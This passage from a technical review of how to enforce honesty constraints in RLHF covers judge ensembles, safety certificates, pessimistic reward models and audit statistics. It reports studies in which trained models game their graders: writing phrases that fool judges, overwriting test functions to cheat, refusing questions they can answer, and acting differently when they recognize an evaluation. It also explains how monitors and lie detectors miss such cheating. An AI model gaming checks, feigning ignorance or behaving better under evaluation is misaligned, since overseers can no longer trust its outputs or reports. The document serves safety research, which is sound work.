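Optimization makes shared error more serious because it searches for answers with favorable errors. Suppose a policy generates K candidates and an ensemble selects the one with the best mean score. Let v be the variance of the mean error, and assume that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. Afrin and Shihab prove that, apart from any constant offset, the selected answer's average overstatement is at most

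√(2v log K)

The proof bounds the largest error among the K candidates the way Aouad and colleagues bound the gain in reward, with log K in place of the KL divergence. The average loss in true quality, compared with the best candidate, is at most twice that bound.

The proof bounds the largest error among all candidates, so it also applies when the policy chooses the most helpful answer that passes an honesty constraint. If at least one candidate always passes and the judges have no offset, the chosen answer's true dishonesty exceeds the threshold by at most √(2v log K) on average.

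The table gives this bound for judges with an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6.

| Candidates | One judge | Five judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 |

An unlimited panel of judges can screen about 2,150 candidates with the same guarantee as one judge screening 100, so its guarantee is weaker if it screens 10,000. This is a real gain for best-of-n, but reinforcement learning can easily use it up.

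The bound grows slowly with K, which is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on the errors staying well behaved. Afrin and Shihab extend it to a search that adapts to earlier scores, as long as the errors meet the same condition after every step. Reinforcement learning may well violate this condition, since each update favors answers that the errors make look better than they are. Afrin and Shihab acknowledge that the extension doesn't cover training in which the condition fails.

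### Tests on real models

Afrin and Shihab tested ensembles of reward models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with known answers. They generated 32 solutions to each problem with a small language model and used ensembles of up to five reward models to choose among them. Ensembles of five selected a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than single reward models did, and overestimated the quality of the selected solutions less.

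They also compared the plain mean with five other rules, including the worst case, a disagreement penalty, weights based on the judges' correlations, and CARE. No rule clearly beat the mean, which chose a correct solution for 10.0% of the 120 test problems, compared with 7.5% to 10.8% for the other rules. The test could easily have missed a moderate difference, because only 41% of the problems had any correct solution among the candidates. Kohli similarly found that stable methods of weighting votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

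In another test, a panel of four reward models from three families was equivalent to only about 1.5 judges. With 32 candidates, the panel overstated the selected answer's quality by about a third to a half less than a single judge did, but the quality gap between the selected answer and the best candidate shrank by only 10% to 15%. An ensemble can therefore make scores look more realistic without choosing much better answers.

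The theory also yields a certificate, a limit on the selection error that developers can calculate from a sample of checked answers. On the math problems, the certificate was valid but uninformative, because the limit was as wide as the scoring scale in all 855 settings. It was this wide because the allowance for sampling error with 80 pairs of solutions was about 0.61, while the typical estimated error variance was 0.017. A useful certificate would have required about 100,000 pairs.

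For honesty, even that many pairs might not be enough. The method needs two outside measures of the truth whose errors are unrelated, because a single flawed measure makes all judges appear to share its errors. The math problems have exact answers, which gave one reliable measure. On open-ended prompts, Afrin and Shihab compared two stronger reward models that could have served as outside measures, but the models' scores were negatively correlated (−0.21).

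These tests only selected from fixed candidates. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a policy against an ensemble on the same kind of math problems. Four language models read each solution and were asked "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the average log-probability they gave to "Yes". One of the four was the policy itself, and the other three came from different developers and did not change.

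Accuracy rose at first but collapsed with further training, while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The policy had learned patterns of reasoning that most of the judges approved even when the solution was wrong. A policy trained with itself as the only judge had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Adding three judges made the reward smoother but did not prevent the same kind of collapse.

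A small amount of outside evidence helped much more. When Rentschler and Roberts used a single judge and put the correct answer in its prompt for 1% of the problems, accuracy declined only slightly, and with 10% it remained stable. The ensemble averaged its scores, so a worst-case rule might have lasted longer. But the result is consistent with Afrin and Shihab's proof that correcting shared error requires information from outside the panel. For an honesty constraint, that information would be a set of prompts for which developers know what the policy believes.

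### Judges that learned from the same raters

Cost models for honesty are likely to share the error that matters most, because they learn from people with similar weaknesses. In the earlier example, raters trusted confident lies more than hedged truths. Five cost models trained on enough of those labels would all learn the same ranking. Averaging them would remove the small differences caused by their random seeds, so the ensemble would estimate the raters' opinion more precisely without getting closer to honesty. The worst-case rule would also preserve the wrong ranking.

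Lie detectors that read a model's activations may be less independent than they seem, even though they don't judge the text as a rater would. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested nine earlier detectors, including one trained on Cundy and Gleave's DolusChat data, on cases where the true answer breaks an instruction. For example, the prompt asks for a sum in square brackets, and the detector separately scores the right number in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. A detector that guessed would rank the true answer as more truthful half the time. Eight of the nine did so less than 40% of the time, and the DolusChat detector did so only 3% of the time.

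These detectors differed in training data and method, but most had apparently learned to treat obedience as a sign of truth. Combining them would not remove this shared error. Von Klinski and colleagues instead trained a new detector on examples in which truth and instructions conflict, and it ranked every such pair correctly. They designed the training data with this test in mind, so the detector may have other weaknesses.

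Shared false alarms can also do damage. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or admit that they didn't know. An answer earned 1 point if the judge accepted it and nothing otherwise, and "I don't know" always earned half a point. Strict judges tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct answers of this kind in the training data. The model trained with that judge then refused to answer 98% of the held-out questions about former-state capitals whose answers it had previously known.

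When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the model gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused. The reward was meant to teach the model to admit ignorance honestly, but it had taught the model to say "I don't know" to questions it could answer.

Using a panel of judges did not prevent models from refusing questions they could have answered. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three judges from other developers also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. Yue and Vance trained two models with a majority vote of five judges as the reward, and the models refused to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known.

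Errors about single answers were much less harmful. When a judge accepted a wrong answer, the trained model usually repeated it only on that question, but when a judge rejected a whole kind of question, this had a lasting effect on new questions. This suggests an ensemble is most useful against errors that would have spread little anyway, at least in short factual answers.

Yue and Vance also tried a reward that used no judge. They asked the untrained model each question 32 times and treated its most common answer as correct if at least 20 of the samples agreed. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned points. The trained models did about as well as those trained with an answer key, and refused only 9% and 11% of the questions about former-state capitals whose answers they had known.

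This method resembles the way Ren and colleagues elicit a belief by repeating a neutral question, so it comes closer to measuring honesty than a judge of correctness does. It is weak when an overconfident model keeps giving the same wrong answer, and developers need some labeled questions to set the cutoff. But these weaknesses don't come from the habits of human raters, so adding such a check to a panel of text graders could lower the correlation between their errors more than adding another text grader would. The check works only for questions with short answers that are easy to compare.

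## Conservative penalties and statistical safety tests

A worst-case ensemble is cautious because any member can reject an answer. Developers can also train cautiously with a single cost model, then test the finished policy on held-out prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues do both in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, using a method called HC-RLHF. It extends Safe RLHF, so its cost model scores harm, but the same procedure could use an honesty score.

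### Training with a safety margin

HC-RLHF first sets some prompts aside for a final test. On the rest, it trains a policy to maximize reward subject to

average cost + K × standard deviation of the costs ≤ threshold

Safe RLHF limits only the average. The second term pushes the average below the threshold, which makes the policy more likely to pass the test. The size of this margin depends on

K = 4 × t₁/√B + 2 × t₂/√n

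where B is the number of answers in a training batch and n is the number of test prompts. The values t₁ and t₂ come from Student's t-distribution, which describes how far a sample average can stray from the true one. Both are about 1.3 if the developer accepts a 10% risk of error. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. Some inflation is necessary because training checks the constraint again and again on the same prompts, and a policy may seem to comply by luck. With 128 answers per batch and 4,000 test prompts, K is about 0.5.

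The margin penalizes uneven batches. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +8 satisfied Safe RLHF's constraint because they average −0.1. Their standard deviation is 2.7, so with K at 0.5 the mean plus K standard deviations is 1.25, and the batch fails at a threshold of 0. But a very harmful answer can still pass if the others score low enough. Nine answers at −5 and one at +15 have a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 6, so the same sum is exactly 0 and the batch passes.

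An unusually low cost also raises the standard deviation. With K at 0.5, the paper's gradient formula implies that lowering an answer's cost stops helping once the cost is more than two standard deviations below the average. This could be useful because an extremely low cost may reflect an error in the learned cost model, but it could also discourage unusually frank answers.

### The held-out test

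After training, the policy answers the test prompts and the cost model scores the answers. The method then calculates an upper bound on the policy's true average cost:

upper bound = average cost + t × standard deviation/√n

Suppose the answers to 4,000 test prompts have an average cost of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 3. The margin is then 0.06, so the upper bound is −0.14. This is below the threshold of 0, so the policy passes. If the average were −0.05, the bound would be +0.01, and the method would return "No Solution Found" instead of a policy.

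The method can return a policy that violates the limit only if the true average cost is above the threshold while the upper bound is not. The bound must then be lower than the true average, which happens with at most the chosen probability (10% in the experiments). This proof assumes that sample averages follow a normal distribution, which is reasonable for thousands of answers unless a few very rare ones have enormous costs. Hoeffding's inequality, which the paper offers as an alternative, requires only that costs stay within a fixed range, but it needs a much wider margin. For costs between −20 and 20, the margin for 4,000 prompts would be 0.68 instead of 0.06.

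The guarantee applies to runs of the method, so it doesn't mean that 90% of the returned policies comply. If every trained policy slightly exceeded the limit, up to 10% of runs would return a policy, and all of those policies would violate the limit. Retraining after a failed test gives such policies more chances to pass. If 20 of them were each tested on fresh prompts, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 88%.

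Chittepu and colleagues define "No Solution Found" as safe and leave the next step to the developer, who might go back to the original model. Going back is safe only if the original model is safe. In the Safe RLHF experiments, crowdworkers labeled about half of the original model's answers harmful.

### Results on three models

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which have between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. By the cost model's own scores, 97% to 99% of the answers from HC-RLHF were safe. GPT-4o-mini compared the two larger models' answers with those of Safe RLHF on 100 new prompts:

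| Model and criterion | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

The stricter constraint evidently didn't make these models less helpful. The differences in harmlessness are small enough that, with only 100 prompts, they might be due to chance.

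To check the guarantee, the researchers trained the smallest model 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 examples. All 30 policies passed the test and met the limit on a large separate set of prompts. With no failures in 30 runs, the true failure rate is below 9.5% with 95% confidence, which is consistent with the promised maximum of 10%. But the test never returned "No Solution Found", so the experiment doesn't show whether it would reject a bad policy.

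A further experiment with Llama used thresholds of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, with one trial each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF failed at −9 and −12.

### What the certificate covers

The certificate covers the average learned cost of the policy's answers to prompts like those in the test. It doesn't cover the cost model's error, which in an earlier example hid a rise of 1.5 points in average dishonesty. Testing on 400,000 prompts instead of 4,000 would shrink the statistical margin from 0.06 to 0.006 but wouldn't reduce that error. The held-out prompts protect against a policy that fits its training prompts too closely, but not against one that has learned to exploit the cost model, because the same cost model scores the test.

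A certified average cost below zero also doesn't correspond to a fixed level of harm, because Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons and dropped the safe/unsafe labels that Safe RLHF uses to set the zero point. Adding 5 to every cost would leave the training loss unchanged but could turn a pass into a failure.

Even by the learned score, 1% to 3% of the answers were unsafe. The certificate permits this because it covers only the average. The fixed penalty used by Pandit and colleagues has the same limitation. They argue that enforcing the limit on every answer would require a worst-case constraint over all possible responses, which would make optimization brittle. The certificate also assumes that the mix of prompts stays the same after release, but Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection, or ask more often for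 things that were rare in training.

### Pessimistic reward models

HC-RLHF takes the learned score as given. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, change the score itself, so that it no longer overrates the answers a policy would exploit. They start with an ordinary reward model and repeat three steps:

1. A base policy writes up to 128 drafts for a prompt (64 in most experiments), and the current reward model picks its favorite.
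2. The reward model is adjusted to lower the favorite's score relative to an answer from a reference policy.
3. The same adjustment includes a penalty for mispredicting the human comparisons that the reward model originally learned from.

Suppose raters preferred concise summaries to rambling ones, but never saw a summary that repeats its first sentence five times. The original reward model may rate such a summary very highly. The adjustment can lower that score a lot, because doing so doesn't conflict with any comparison. Concise summaries keep most of their advantage over rambling ones, because otherwise the model would mispredict the raters' choices. For an honesty constraint, the same idea would mean raising the cost of answers that a policy would choose for their helpfulness, as far as the honesty labels allow.

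Xu and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using models with 1 billion parameters. A larger language model compared the results with human-written summaries. With the best of 64 drafts, the pessimistic reward model raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%, though with 128 drafts the gain was only 2.6 percentage points. Reinforcement learning gave a more striking result:

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence from the reference policy |
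|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, training collapsed with the ordinary reward model but not with the pessimistic one. But on this task pessimism did little more than replace the KL penalty, since the best win rates with the two reward models were almost the same. The method did better at continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where it scored 98.3 and ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty scored 91.8. The training labels there came from the same model that judged the results, so the experiment had none of the rater errors that affect honesty labels.

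Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-n selection with the pessimistic reward performs nearly as well as selection with any other reward model, provided the data cover the answers that model would choose. The upper bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that the true reward is among the functions the reward model could learn. This is doubtful for honesty, which depends on beliefs that a cost model can't determine from the text.

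Coverage is the other condition. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured its effect in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They classed an answer as unsupported if it contained a word or word fragment that the reward model's training data gave no reason to expect at that point. The reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.91% of comparisons between supported answers but only 58.10% of those between unsupported ones, and unsupported answers became more common during training. Their method gives unsupported continuations the lowest possible value and leaves the other scores unchanged.

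This avoids blanket caution, but almost a quarter of the comparisons between supported answers were still wrong. Neither method can correct wrong labels. If raters marked many confident lies as honest, the training data covers those lies well, and raising their cost would make the model fit that data worse.

### What pessimism provably buys

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much any method can achieve with an imperfect score. They measure the score's error, ε², as the average squared difference from the truth on the original policy's answers. They measure how far a better policy departs from the original with a coverage coefficient:

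C = average, over the new policy's answers, of (new probability/original probability)

A policy that keeps only a particular 1% of the original policy's answers makes each of them 100 times more probable, so C is 100. A key step in the proofs is

average error under the new policy ≤ √(C × ε²)

which follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It applies equally to a cost model. In the earlier worked example, 5 of every 1,000 drafts were dishonest answers that the cost model missed. Counting each miss as an error of 1 and everything else as 0, ε² is 0.005. A new policy with C at 10 could then give such answers at most 22% of the time, and one with C at 100 at most 71%. These limits are loose, but they concern honesty itself, provided somebody has measured the misses against the truth.

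No method can do much better in the worst case. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that any procedure that relies on the score and the original policy will in some cases fall short of a good policy by at least a quarter of √(C × ε²). Best-of-n can do far worse, because its possible loss grows with √(n × ε²). If the score is off by a full point on one answer in 10,000, ε² is 0.0001. Ignoring constants, the possible loss is 0.1 points with 100 drafts and a full point with 10,000.

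Their own algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches the theoretical limit up to a constant factor. It draws many answers and makes each one's probability proportional to

original probability × max((score − λ)/β, 0)

where β sets the degree of caution and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It then accepts or rejects draws at random so that the final answer follows these probabilities. With β at 0.1, overrating an answer by one point adds at most 10 to its multiplier. Under a KL penalty with the same weight, the error would multiply the answer's probability by about 22,000. Drawing more answers cannot push the result below the guaranteed level, but the best β depends on C and ε², which a developer usually doesn't know.

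In practice, the benefit depended on the quality of the score. On grade-school math problems with a weak reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 solutions (best-of-n) lowered a small model's accuracy by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%, which was not statistically significant. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n improved accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. The comparison somewhat favors the pessimistic method because the researchers tuned β but kept n fixed.

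### The price of caution

A cautious honesty constraint also rejects honest answers. Suppose honest drafts have an average cost of −2 and dishonest ones an average of +1, both with a standard deviation of 1 and a normal distribution. If 100 of 1,000 drafts are dishonest, lowering the threshold has these effects:

| Threshold | Dishonest drafts that pass | Honest drafts rejected | Dishonest share of passing drafts |
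|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 20 | 1.8% |
| −1 | 2 | 143 | 0.3% |
| −2 | 0.1 | 450 | 0.03% |

The first step removes 14 dishonest drafts and 123 honest ones. The second removes only about two more dishonest drafts, along with another 307 honest ones.

*Steering RL Training* describes experiments on how such errors affect what a model learns. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, trained on programming problems where it could cheat by overwriting the function that tested its code. Without any countermeasure, it ended up cheating 79% of the time. In other runs, a monitor flagged suspected cheating during training. In some of these, the penalty for a flagged program equaled the reward for a correct solution. In others, the training algorithm ignored flagged programs, a method called screening.

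Neither countermeasure reduced the model's coding ability when the monitor was perfect, so the losses came from the monitor's errors. Across all monitors, accuracy correlated with final coding performance at 0.75 for penalties and 0.83 for screening. At equal accuracy, screening preserved 2.3 percentage points more coding performance, but cheating rose above 20% in four screening runs and only one penalty run. One monitor, a language model, was right only about half the time during training but caught 85% to 95% of the cheating, so most of its errors were false alarms. Penalties based on this monitor protected against cheating, but the model being trained learned less about programming.

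A larger penalty also increases the points lost to false alarms. In one failed run with a 90% accurate monitor, a cheating program scored 0.5 points if caught and 3.5 if not. The average was 0.8, more than the 0.5 points for an honest but wrong solution, so cheating spread. Raising the penalty from 3 to 4 points would have reduced the average for cheating to −0.1. But if the monitor also flags 10% of innocent programs, the same increase raises their average loss from 0.3 to 0.4 points. And as the lie detector experiments showed, a larger penalty doesn't deter a policy that has found what the monitor misses.

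These experiments measured cheating in code, and results varied widely across the three runs of each setup. The effect of false alarms probably carries over to honesty, where a policy can avoid them by refusing or answering vaguely, much as Yue and Vance's models learned to deny knowing capitals they could name. A safety margin would strengthen the incentive to do this, because a plain answer with a borderline score would no longer pass. Vague answers can also mislead, so a policy that uses them to avoid explicit falsehoods may become less honest under a wider definition of honesty.

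Cautious labeling also has a drawback. Pandit and colleagues labeled a response unsafe if it could help a malicious user, whatever the actual user's intent. A similarly broad rule for honesty would label every false sentence dishonest, including fiction and sincere mistakes.

### What a guarantee about honesty would need

HC-RLHF's test could support a claim about honesty if auditors, not the cost model, judged the answers. Their labels would have to be new, because a policy or developer may already have adapted to older ones, and independent of the cost model, because otherwise they would repeat its misses. They would also have to cover the trained policy's own answers, because training can change which kinds of dishonesty are common.

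Suppose auditors check a random sample of n answers and find no dishonest one. If a share p of all answers is dishonest and auditors recognize every case, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% gives the highest share that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

upper limit on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 answers, the limit is 0.1%. If the auditors find three dishonest answers instead of none, it rises to about 0.26%.

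If auditors also miss some dishonest answers and catch only a share s of them, the audit gives an upper limit on s × p, which must be divided by s to get an upper limit on p.

| Dishonest answers that auditors catch | Upper limit after 3,000 audits that find nothing | Audits needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| Half | 0.2% | 6,000 |
| 5% | 2% | 60,000 |

The second row is a plausible guess for auditors who can't check facts, since people in the lie detection studies recognized 48% of lies. The last row shows what could happen if training had taught the policy to tell lies that auditors miss. A rate that low is conceivable, because the detector in Hollinsworth and colleagues' experiments flagged only 2% to 9% of the lies that models told without instruction. An audit that finds nothing looks the same in all three cases, so the developer needs to estimate s separately.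 Planting known lies in the sample would make this possible, but only for lies like those planted.

To catch more, auditors need evidence that the raters behind the cost model didn't have, such as logs of what an AI agent did or the policy's answers to neutral questions about the same facts. Cundy estimates that a detailed check of one coding transcript costs thousands of dollars. At that price, 3,000 checks would cost millions. Each audit also provides this guarantee only once, so a developer who retrains the policy on the findings, or tries several policies until one passes, needs new labels.

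Even a 0.1% limit on dishonest answers is far from strict priority. It would allow a service that gives a million answers a day to give 1,000 dishonest ones. These could also be concentrated on the prompts where dishonesty earns the most reward. If 1% of prompts ask for an opinion on the user's own work, the policy could flatter dishonestly on a tenth of them without exceeding the overall limit. Developers can reduce this risk by auditing such prompts separately, but they need a separate sample of 3,000 answers to test each group against the same limit.

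Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's finding that its models sometimes recognized when they were being evaluated and changed their behavior. A model that is honest in an audit may therefore be less honest in ordinary use. Auditors can avoid much of this problem by sampling real conversations, but they then discover a dishonest answer only after a user has received it.
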